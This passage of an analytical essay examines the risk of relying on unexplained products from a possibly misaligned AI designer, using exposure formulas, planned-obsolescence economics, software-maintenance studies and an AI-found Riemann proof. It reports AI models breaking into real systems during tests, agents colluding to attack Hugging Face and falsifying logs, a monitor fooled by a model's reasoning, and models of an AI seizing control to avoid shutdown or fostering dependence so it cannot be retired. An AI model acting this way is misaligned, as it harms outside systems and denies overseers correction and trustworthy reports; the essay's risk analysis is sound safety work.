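Rerunning the program also added no danger, however many times the team did it. An evolutionary algorithm only searches for designs that score well on the measure its users give it. It can't infer from the change of orbit that the team is under pressure, or decide to sabotage the second antenna. It might exploit an error in the simulator, but tests of the real antenna could catch that. A misaligned AI asked for the same redesign might treat the request as another opportunity to do harm.

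If the operators had their own program for designing enzymes and a simulator good enough to score the results, they could, like NASA, make every revision without going back to the maker. But they would have to guard the program, unlike NASA, because it would contain the dangerous know-how.

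## How the risk of repeated queries adds up

Unlike NASA's engineers with their antenna program, the treatment plant's operators might be querying a misaligned AI, so twenty queries are riskier than one. How much riskier depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. A short formula can still show which of those probabilities matter, and how dangerous the design method must be to justify keeping it secret and making the extra queries. All the inputs below are illustrative.

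### From one query to two hundred

Let *m* be the chance that the maker is misaligned, *q* the chance that a misaligned maker causes a catastrophe on any one query, and *n* the number of queries.

If the maker is misaligned, it gets through one query without a catastrophe with probability 1 − *q*, and through all *n* with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. But the maker is misaligned only with probability *m*, so

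exposure = *m* [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

If *m* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.02, one query carries an exposure of 0.002, or 1 in 500. Across 20 queries, a misaligned maker has a 33 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the exposure is 0.033. Across 200 queries, that chance rises to 98 percent and the exposure to 0.098. Exposure can never exceed *m*, because more queries don't make an aligned maker misaligned.

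Queries carry independent risks only if each one goes to a separately drawn system, with its own 10 percent chance of being misaligned. In that case, a 0.002 chance of disaster per query gives a 0.039 chance of at least one disaster over 20 queries and a 0.33 chance over 200.

| Queries | Exposure, same maker throughout | Exposure, separately drawn maker each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
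| 20 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| 200 | 0.098 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.98 |

Real users' exposure will fall between the two columns, because developers replace their models. If the operators spread 200 queries evenly over four models, and each model's alignment was independent of the others', their exposure would be 0.23.

Successive models are probably not independent, though. Developers train them on similar data with similar methods, and their ordinary mistakes are already alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for accuracy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62 percent had security flaws and that the models made broadly the same errors. A training flaw that made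 one model misaligned could plausibly do the same to its successor, and then the risk from 200 queries to four models would be closer to the risk from 200 queries to one.

However, safeguards that share faults add less protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each have a 0.1 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if they always fail together, it is still 0.1. Operators who want a second AI to check the maker's work should therefore choose one as different from the maker as possible.

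Published estimates of risk in use often rely on a simpler method. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate in tests by the number of queries it will receive. This is a reasonable way to predict how many bad answers a chatbot will give in a year, but according to the paper, the method doesn't model correlated or adversarial behaviour.

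Some evidence suggests that one model's failures are correlated. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, gave models two versions of the documents for each question. A model that got the first version wrong was 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as one that got the first right. Most of the errors therefore came from lasting false beliefs rather than chance. In the formula, with *m* and *q* as above, one harmful act by a maker would make a second about ten times as likely, because it would reveal that the maker was misaligned. Mistakes about mortgages are very different from sabotage, but they suggest that repeated queries to the same model are not independent.

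### When withholding the explanation pays

Suppose that the operators expect to make 20 queries if they take the sequence alone, and that with an explanation they would need only one. Their exposure is 0.033 without the explanation and 0.002 with it. Withholding it pays only if the hazard avoided is greater than the difference:

hazard avoided > *m* [(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)²⁰] ≈ 0.031

The explained answer is longer and may be more dangerous. If its *q* is 0.10 instead of 0.02, the exposure from that single query is 0.01, and the threshold falls to about 0.023. One answer that is five times as dangerous is still better than 19 more ordinary ones.

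This assumes that one query is enough to get a usable explanation, which Naur would have doubted. If the operators needed 15 ordinary queries to learn how to revise the enzyme, the threshold would fall to 0.007. If they needed 30, learning the method would expose them more than querying the system for every revision, so reducing exposure would not be a reason to ask for it.

The number of revisions matters too. With ten, the earlier estimate for the enzyme over thirty years, the threshold would be about 0.018.

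Halving *m* halves every threshold, but as *q* increases, the threshold rises and then falls. At *q* = 0.0001, even a misaligned maker probably wouldn't cause the catastrophe in 20 queries, so the threshold is only 0.0002. The threshold is highest, at about 0.081, when *q* is near 0.15. At *q* = 0.9, a misaligned maker would probably cause the catastrophe at the first query, which the operators make in either case, so the threshold is 0.01. Operators who accept that *m* is 0.1, and who think that secrecy avoids more than a 0.081 chance of catastrophe, should withhold the explanation whatever they believe about *q*.

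The danger may also differ between queries. A maker that intends harm can put a trap in the original enzyme. If the first query had a *q* of 0.3 and each later one only 0.001, all 19 revisions would add 0.0013 to the exposure. But a revision may be more dangerous than the first query, because by then the maker has learned what the operators test and how badly they need its help. The threshold depends heavily on which of these is closer to the truth, and no experiment has settled the question.

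### When the AI stays in use anyway

Suppose other people also use the maker and will send it 200 queries whatever the operators decide. The maker then gets 220 queries if the operators take the sequence alone and 201 if they take the explanation. The difference in exposure is only about 0.00055, less than a fiftieth of the earlier threshold, so a very small hazard is now enough to justify withholding the explanation.

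This is because a misaligned maker has a 98 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during the other 200 queries, so the operators' own queries can make a difference only in the remaining 2 percent of cases. **Dependence therefore matters most when people could otherwise switch the AI off.** If the AI will stay in heavy use for other reasons, one plant's dependence adds almost nothing to the danger, although the total danger is much greater.

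This reasoning is sound for one plant but can be misleading when many plants follow it. If 11 plants each expect to make 20 queries, for a total of 220, each can correctly calculate that asking for an explanation would lower the exposure by only 0.00055. These reductions add up to about 0.006. But if all 11 asked for explanations and made one query each, the exposure would fall from 0.099 to 0.020. That reduction of 0.079 is 13 times as large as the sum, because each explanation lowers the exposure more when the other plants have already reduced their queries.

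A government that sets rules for all the plants should therefore use the larger figure. It should also count the hazard across all of them, since the method is more likely to leak if 11 plants have it than if one does.

The option to switch off is most valuable when people learn something bad about the maker. Suppose that after the first query the operators find evidence that raises *m* from 0.1 to 0.5. If they can revise the enzyme themselves, they can stop querying. If they can't, and they make the other 19 queries anyway, the exposure from those queries is about 0.16.

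### What a safe record shows

If the operators have made 20 queries and nothing has gone wrong, they have some reason to trust the maker more. An aligned maker would always produce this record, whereas a misaligned one with a *q* of 0.02 would produce it 67 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of misalignment as

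*m*′ = *m*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*m*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + (1 − *m*)]

*m* falls from 0.10 to about 0.07 after 20 safe queries, and to 0.002 after 200. The next query is then less dangerous than the first, but the formula the operators used to calculate their exposure at the start already accounts for this improvement, so they shouldn't subtract it from the result.

The calculation assumes that a misaligned maker acts at random moments. If it instead waits for its best moment, its record until then would look exactly like an aligned maker's, and *m* would still be 0.10 after 20 or even 200 safe queries.

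People don't know which sort of misaligned maker they might have. If half of the original 0.10 belongs to makers that act at random and half to makers that wait, 20 safe queries lower *m* to 0.085. *m* never falls below 0.053, however many safe queries follow.

Would a misaligned AI wait? Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies an AI that earns a reward *r* at every step for as long as it runs. At each step people shut it down with probability *p*. At any time the AI can pay a one-off cost *C* to take control permanently, and the attempt always succeeds. The AI values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of its present value. If it never attacks, it can expect

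*r* / [1 − γ(1 − *p*)]

and if it attacks at once, it can expect

−*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, these come to about 50*r* and 99*r* − *C*, so the AI gains from attacking if *C* is less than about 49*r*. Nothing in this model changes over time, so the AI either attacks at the first step, when it would gain most, or never attacks. If real makers behaved this way, nearly all the danger would come from the first query, and dependence would add very little exposure.

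A maker of enzymes is different because its position improves with time. After ten years, more plants may rely on it and fewer engineers may be able to manage without it. Taking control would then have smaller drawbacks for the maker or a better chance of success, so a far-sighted maker would have a reason to wait. Relying on the maker could therefore make its safe record weaker evidence that it will stay safe.

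### The break-ins of 2026

Two investigations in 2026 give some idea of how AI systems behave when they go wrong in practice. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected.

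Seven test runs were involved. Six turned up after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs out of that total is about one in 69 million.

Anthropic then built a simulation of one incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had caused the original incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The risk per use can therefore be one in many millions on average but above 50 percent in particular circumstances. Operators estimating *q* need a value for the situation they will be in, such as an urgent repair with unclear instructions, because an average over ordinary use could be far too low.

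The failures also came in clusters. Four of Anthropic's seven runs were attempts at the same test, and all four attacked the same target.

The clustering was much stronger in an incident at OpenAI in July. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined it.

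An agent's chance of joining depended mostly on whether it had found the board. Anyone who had measured how agents behave in isolation and assumed they were independent would have badly underestimated the chance that hundreds would misbehave at once. If many treatment plants query copies of the same maker, anyone estimating the risk from those copies could make the same mistake.

Both investigations also give reasons to be careful with a safe record, because some queries that looked safe may not have been. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. At OpenAI, agents experimented with falsifying the record of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent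 of the transcripts they evaluated.

Neither case provides an estimate of *q* as the formula defines it. Neither caused a catastrophe, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had aims beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. The OpenAI agents were mainly acting to fool the program that scored their test. The systems in both cases pursued an assigned task recklessly or dishonestly. A maker that waits years for an opportunity would be a different and more serious problem.

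### Planned obsolescence

The operators may expect an enzyme to need four revisions, or five queries in total. But *n* affects exposure only if the maker is misaligned, and a misaligned maker could design the enzyme to need more revisions. The exposure is about 0.01 with five queries and 0.033 if the maker can arrange for 20. Estimates based on products from honest makers will therefore be too low when the maker is misaligned.

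Economists have studied a similar motive in companies that practice *planned obsolescence*, which means making products with wastefully short lives so that customers have to buy again. Informed customers will pay less for a product that wears out sooner, so it seems at first that a company that could make it last longer at no extra cost should do so and charge more.

The flaw in this argument is that anyone who sells durable goods competes with their own future sales, as Coase (1972) showed in *Durability and Monopoly*. In his example, as retold by the economics site VoxEU, a monopolist owns all the land in the United States and would like to sell only part of it, at a high price. After that sale, though, the owner could make more money by selling some of the rest for less, and then some more. Buyers foresee this and wait, so the owner can't get the high price.

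Goods that wear out reduce this problem. Bulow's *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986) gives an example with two periods and no interest. In each period, customers will pay 100 − *x* dollars to use a machine if *x* machines are available. A machine costs $20 to build in the first period, however long it lasts, and $10 in the second.

A monopolist that rents out its machines builds 45, makes them all last for both periods, and earns $4,050. If it has to sell them, it does best to build 40, with half designed to wear out after the first period, and then sell 35 more. This earns $3,725. Selling only machines that last would earn at most $3,645, even though they cost no more to make.

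Bulow's result depends on how the company is paid and whether it has rivals. A company that rents out machines loses money when they wear out, so it has no reason to shorten their lives. A company that expects competitors has a reason to make its machines last, because customers who already own a working machine are less likely to buy from a newcomer. By the same logic as in the rental case, the operators would do better to pay an AI company a fixed annual fee for clean water than a fee for each revision.

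Bulow also assumes that customers know how long a product will last. He sets aside the case in which they can't tell before they buy, since a company can then save money by making shoddy goods. People who receive an unexplained enzyme are in that position, because they can't tell whether a short life was unavoidable.

A company may also be able to shorten a product's life after selling it. *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence* (Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev, 2025) models a monopolist that can do this in a second period, for example with a software update. In the model, the monopolist always does so, even though it would earn more if it could commit in advance not to. Every revision of the enzyme gives the maker a similar opportunity. The maker could fix the problem with cold water and introduce another that appears two years later.

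The usual remedies for hold-up by commercial vendors, such as binding promises and better-chosen fees, wouldn't work on a misaligned AI that wants access to the plant. An AI could also acquire the habit of leaving out explanations without having that aim. If a developer trained its models to maximise repeat business, the training might favour products that bring customers back, even if nobody at the company intended it.

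### Do models write code that only they can maintain?

There is no controlled evidence that they do. The closest experiment, in *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models treat their own code differently from other models' code. The researchers took functions from open-source projects written in Rust, had five models write their own versions from a description, and kept the versions that passed the projects' tests. Each model then had to make the same change to every version, including its own.

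The four models with openly available weights usually changed their own code less than other models' code. This was true in 14 of 16 comparisons, 7 of which were statistically significant. When they edited another model's code, they tended to make changes nobody had asked for, such as renaming a variable. The fifth model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, did not show this pattern.

Smaller changes did not reliably mean better results. The table gives the share of edits that passed every test.

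| Model making the edit | On its own code | On the other four models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 66% | 50–70% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 49–68% |
| Olmo3 7B | 24% | 12–20% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 42% | 28–41% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 67–72% |

Only the two Olmo models did best on their own code. Every model, including Haiku, did worst on Haiku's code. This doesn't prove that Haiku writes code that is hard to change, because each model contributed a different set of functions and Haiku's may have been harder. But if models wrote code that only they could maintain, Haiku's lead should have been much larger on its own code than on other models' code. It led the next-best model by 7.5 percentage points on its own code and by 6.3 points on code written by Olmo3 7B.

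Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed working functions from real projects and had an AI agent write them again. The agent then tried to solve a further problem, once on top of its own code and once on top of the original human code. In 16 comparisons, covering four models and four sets of problems, the agents did worse on their own code in 12, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and better in 3.

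The usual measures of complexity and length in the first round of code did not explain the gap. The clearest sign of trouble in that code was a small change in how the agent's version handled bad inputs or errors. For instance, the human version might stop with an error where the agent's silently continued with an empty value. Such changes create a problem for everyone who works on the code later, including the agent.

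Patel and colleagues did not test how well people maintain an agent's code, which is what the operators would most like to know. That code may be no harder to read than human code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared the two across 2,735 programming tasks and found them about equally readable overall, though with different kinds of flaws.

Models steer users toward dependence in one measurable way, but the dependence is on a company's services, not on the model itself. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as storage or translation, which several companies offered. Ten of the models came from companies with ties to one of those services, and the other three, which had no such ties, served as a comparison.

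When the models only answered a prompt, six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than the comparison models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When they worked as agents and built a set of files, the largest gap grew to 39.2 points. Early choices also persisted. After one Google model chose a Google service in the first file, it used Google services about 90 percent of the time in later files that didn't require them.

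Catal and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of intent, and they did not measure how hard it would be for users to switch. Any competent programmer could replace the service. Still, the bias is a real example of a model's output making users more dependent on one supplier without anyone asking for it, and most users probably would not notice.

All of these experiments used ordinary tasks and gave the models no reason to make themselves indispensable. The results are evidence that models from 2025 and early 2026 don't tend to do so by accident, but they don't rule out that a much more capable, misaligned model would do it on purpose. The experiments also didn't cover enzymes.

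### A maker that nobody can dismiss

A maker can benefit from dependence without sabotaging anything. If a city depends on the maker for clean water, the maker can ask for more computing power, fewer checks or wider access, and the city will find it difficult to refuse. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a classification of ways AI systems might act against their users' interests, includes a model that creates conditions that require its continued use. It warns that such a model would be extremely difficult to retire.

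Dependence may also make an open attack less likely. In Saklakov's model, the AI attacks to avoid being shut down. If people become so dependent that *p*, the chance of a shutdown at each step, falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the AI can expect about 91*r* without attacking. An attack then benefits the AI only if the losses from attacking are less than about 8*r*, compared with 49*r* before. If people would never shut the AI down, it has nothing to gain from attacking.

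This offers little reassurance, because the AI in that example is safer only in that it already has what it wanted. The model leaves out everything a misaligned AI might want besides staying switched on. People who could never shut it down also couldn't correct it if it misused its position.

AI systems also depend on people. AI Impacts, an AI research organisation, argues in a post that an AI which killed everyone would probably doom itself. People run the power stations that supply its electricity, and they make the chips it runs on, which last about five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to make new chips is unwritten and passes from engineer to engineer. An AI with long-term goals would take an enormous risk by getting rid of those engineers before it had shown that it could do their work.

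The AI could practise first, but AI Impacts replies that people would notice an AI building its own chip factory far more easily than they would notice it deceiving them. The AI could also persuade or coerce the necessary people, though there are many of them, spread around the world. One critical commenter thinks the post overstates how hard the AI's problems are, because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's point of view.

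The argument is strongest against sudden extermination and much weaker against the harms that dependence makes easier. A maker that needs people to run power stations can still demand fewer checks on its work and do great damage short of killing everyone. People's control over electricity and chips also helps the operators less than it helps a government, because the operators could threaten to have the maker switched off only if somebody else could keep the water clean.

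## Whether people can take over a product they were never taught

If the operators had to stop using the AI system that made the enzyme, someone would have to learn to change the enzyme without ever having had it explained to them. The closest evidence comes from software, where people often inherit programs they didn't write, and from mathematics, where AI systems have recently produced proofs that no person has read in full.

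### Students who got stuck in their own code

Programmers use the term *comprehension debt* for the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to change it. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) looked for this gap in a course at Karlstad University in Sweden. The 207 undergraduates worked in teams of four to six and spent eight weeks building an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. They could use any AI tools, and they kept diaries. Ahmad analysed 621 entries, about three per student.

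The diaries describe four habits that built up the debt. Students pasted in code they didn't understand. They asked an AI about a fragment without showing it the rest of the program, so the answer often didn't fit. They used the AI instead of doing the reading and error-tracing that would have taught them how the program worked. And they often knew too little to notice when the AI was wrong.

The teams worked in two-week stages, so they soon had to change code they had accepted earlier. One student, whose code had worked well at first, reported "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax" when it needed changes. Other students used the same tools to learn. One rewrote the AI's code and made sure they understood it before adding it to the project.

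Diaries can show that students got stuck like this, but not how many did. Ahmad didn't test what the students understood or compare them with a class that had no AI. Beginners also got lost in their own programs before they had AI.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied a more advanced group of 43 students at the University of Victoria in Canada. Margaret-Anne Storey, one of the researchers, also coached the student team that could no longer make simple changes to its own program. The students designed and built a web application over a semester. In the second half, the course required them to fix at least three weaknesses in their own code and add new features, including a way for an AI agent to book rooms.

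Some of them couldn't understand the program they had made, so they relied on the AI even more. The operators risk the same kind of dependence on a larger scale.

Relaxed deadlines and some teaching on how to work with AI helped some of the stuck students catch up. They had the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain the result. Cassee and colleagues did not detect the problem with multiple-choice survey questions; it came out only when students described their experience in their own words. A manager who asks staff to rate how well they understand a system might also miss it.

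### A randomised trial of learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior programmers. All of them used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They completed two short programming tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code if they asked. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

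The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which people need to do before they can repair it. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole job typically scored below 40 percent. Those who asked it to explain the code it had written, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, typically scored 65 percent or more. However, participants chose how to use it, so the higher scores may reflect better programmers asking better questions.

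If the result carries over to enzymes, giving the operators an explanation will do little unless they also have to use it. A plant could file the maker's explanation and still send every problem to the maker, and after a few years its staff would be hardly better off than if they had never asked for one.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the results can't show how much either group would remember a year later, when the first revision might be due.

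### Taking over code from a stranger

In the experiment closest to the operators' situation, programmers had to extend code that other people had written. Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, recruited 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these versions at random and developed it further without AI.

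The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whichever kind they received. In the first phase, the assistant had cut the median time for the task by about 31 percent.

This finding and those of the student studies can both be true because the comparisons are different. Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so nobody had what Naur called the program's theory, and AI-assisted code was no harder for them than ordinary code. The students would normally have understood their own programs from writing them, but they lost that advantage by letting an AI do the writing. A company that inherits a human-written program can often call the person who wrote it, whereas everyone except the maker is new to an unexplained deliverable.

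Borg's findings conflict with those of Patel and colleagues, whose AI agents usually did worse when they built on agent-written code than on human-written code. The agent-written code in Patel's study consisted of whole functions that agents wrote alone, while Borg's participants supervised an assistant and could reject its suggestions. That may explain the difference, or people may cope better than agents with the flaws in agent-written code.

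In another small experiment, summarised by Cassee and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues gave ten advanced students three hours to make a substantial change to an unfamiliar program. Half of them had ChatGPT. Nine of the ten got stuck at least once. Students with ChatGPT who understood the program only moderately well completed a task that comparable students without it did not. So help from a second AI may let people revise a product they only partly understand, but completing one revision doesn't mean they now understand it.

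These studies probably make takeover look harder than it is in one respect, because they gave students short tasks. A professional team with a month to study a program would do better than a student with three hours. But the studies probably also make takeover look easier than it is, because the programs were small and a competent programmer could have written any of them. The operators' enzyme might rest on ideas that no human expert has had, and none of the programs in the experiments did.

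### What the computers certified

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all the remaining zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, so the proof tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

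The proof came without a readable paper. It consisted of 175,187 files containing 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It is a nearly pure example of an unexplained deliverable, although Alpöge plans to write a proper account.

A day later the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the checks. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in those files was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written by different programmers accepted the proof.

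These checks would also work against a dishonest maker. The checkers read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every proof (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). During 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but had just written a checker, con-leche, that is formally proven never to accept a false result.

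Outside mathematicians repeated the work. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the five main theorems, which also cover a family of functions related to zeta, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records a run in which one independent checker took about 28 minutes to go through the 1,484,729 definitions and statements that the theorems rest on.

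So mathematicians could be sure of the result within about a day, but they had learned almost nothing else. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for work with Lean (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

The theorem will never need revision, but mathematicians value a proof largely for its methods, which they hope to adapt to other problems. To adapt this one, they would have to know which of the 17 million lines contain the new ideas and which are routine, and the certificate doesn't help them tell the two apart.

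### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, written with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a "readable" one of about 300,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shrank to less than a two-hundredth of its length in five days, but this may not mean that people were quickly coming to understand it, because the original was much longer than it needed to be. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and admitted to making the text long on purpose, since it would be unreadable anyway. The real length was 60,000 pages,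 and Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

That admission was about the written text, and it isn't clear how much of the Lean code was also padding. If much of the code was unnecessary, part of the shortening only removed material that nobody needed to understand. Length is a poor guide to understanding anyway, since the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

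The short version of the proof also isn't an example of people taking over a product without its maker, because Claude helped write it and the other people who wrote it worked for Claude's developer. The operators would be doing much the same if they asked the maker to simplify its enzyme. Mathematicians could safely accept Claude's help because they could check the new proof as completely as the old one, but nobody can check an enzyme that completely.

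### What people have understood since

Mathematicians began to map the proof within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and describes how they fit together.

A zero to the right of the 1/2 line would make the primes deviate from the smooth estimate in a recognisable way. The proof constructs certain weighted sums over the primes and shows that they stay below a limit throughout the range from *Y* to *Y*³ᐟ², for arbitrarily large values of *Y*. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums past that limit somewhere, so there are none. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either.

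Experts understand the last two of those steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the limit. To prove it, Claude and Alpöge used chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For sums up to *x*, a chain has about √*x* lifts, or about a thousand when *x* is a million.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, in the style of traditional number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The first draft had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide covers only the zeta function. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which the draft of 22 November proves outright, so the gaps are in the hardest part. The Lean proof leaves no doubt about the conclusion, but anyone who wants to know why the inequality holds will have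 to wait for a later draft or read the code.

This was two days after the release, so the gaps are little evidence of how hard the proof will eventually be to understand. The drafts show that experts with AI help can get an overview of an enormous unexplained product very quickly, and that they would need much more than an overview to adapt it.

Other AI proofs have been easier to understand. Earlier in the autumn an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that still rules out zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that one mathematician called the proof's implications "staggering", and that human experts have unpacked it, unlike other recent ones.

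### Does a proof have to give insight?

Some scholars doubt that a proof nobody understands should count as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that proofs have traditionally been arguments that people could understand and share. A mathematician who doubts a theorem can in principle work through its proof without trusting anyone. Formal proofs spell out every inference, so a machine can check them without anyone understanding the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should be shareable and intelligible and, above all, give people insight, which the Lean files so far do not.

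One could reply that this dispute is about a word. The Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not the 17 million lines count as a proof, and people who only need to know that it is true can rely on it. Similarly, the operators may not care whether their enzyme counts as good science if it cleans the water.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) argues that people can't separate useful answers from understanding, because without understanding they can't work out what they need to know. A customer who asks mathematicians only for answers will often ask the wrong question.

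Cohn is writing about mathematics, but the point also applies to the enzyme. Suppose it starts to work poorly and the operators ask the maker for a faster version. If something new in the water is destroying the enzyme, they need a tougher version instead. They would have accepted the exposure that a query involves and received a correct answer that doesn't help them.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, accepts that AI will produce many proofs before anyone understands them. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he called for mathematicians to change what they reward, with less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing results. Tao considers the last stage, finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable.

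Under this programme, people can work out the explanation after they receive the product, with whatever help they trust, and they become able to adapt the product as they do so. This suits mathematics because nothing goes wrong in the meantime. If people take ten years to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the theorem will still be true. The operators could start studying their enzyme on the day it arrives, but the factory upstream may change its chemical before they understand the enzyme well enough to adapt it.

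### How two mathematicians improved on AlphaTensor

People have sometimes improved an unexplained AI product almost at once. In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, an AI system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 125 multiplications for two 5 × 5 matrices. Faster methods use fewer by first adding some of the entries together, then multiplying the sums and combining the products.

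In arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, the best known method for multiplying two 5×5 matrices needed 98 multiplications until AlphaTensor found one that needs 96. AlphaTensor produced a list of the 96 products, which anyone could check by algebra, but no explanation of why 96 were enough.

Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, of Johannes Kepler University in Linz, had a scheme with 95. They began with AlphaTensor's list and kept rewriting it in ways that preserved the answer until one product became unnecessary. Later that year they developed the idea further in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*. They write each product as *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c*, where *a* is a sum of entries from the first matrix, *b* is a sum of entries from the second, and *c* records where the product goes in the answer. If two products have the same *a*, a "flip" replaces them with two others:

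*a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* + *a* ⊗ *b*′ ⊗ *c*′ = *a* ⊗ (*b* + *b*′) ⊗ *c* + *a* ⊗ *b*′ ⊗ (*c*′ − *c*)

Both sides give the same total, so the scheme is still correct. A single flip saves nothing, but a computer can make millions of them at random. Sooner or later two products may come to share both *a* and *b*, and then they merge into one:

*a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* + *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c*′ = *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ (*c* + *c*′)

Kauers and Moosbauer didn't need to know how AlphaTensor had found its scheme, and they made no further use of the system. They could work this way because they were experts on such schemes, the whole scheme fitted on a few pages, and a flip always left it correct. Like NASA's engineers, they had a method for making new versions, which helped them more than an explanation of the old one would have.

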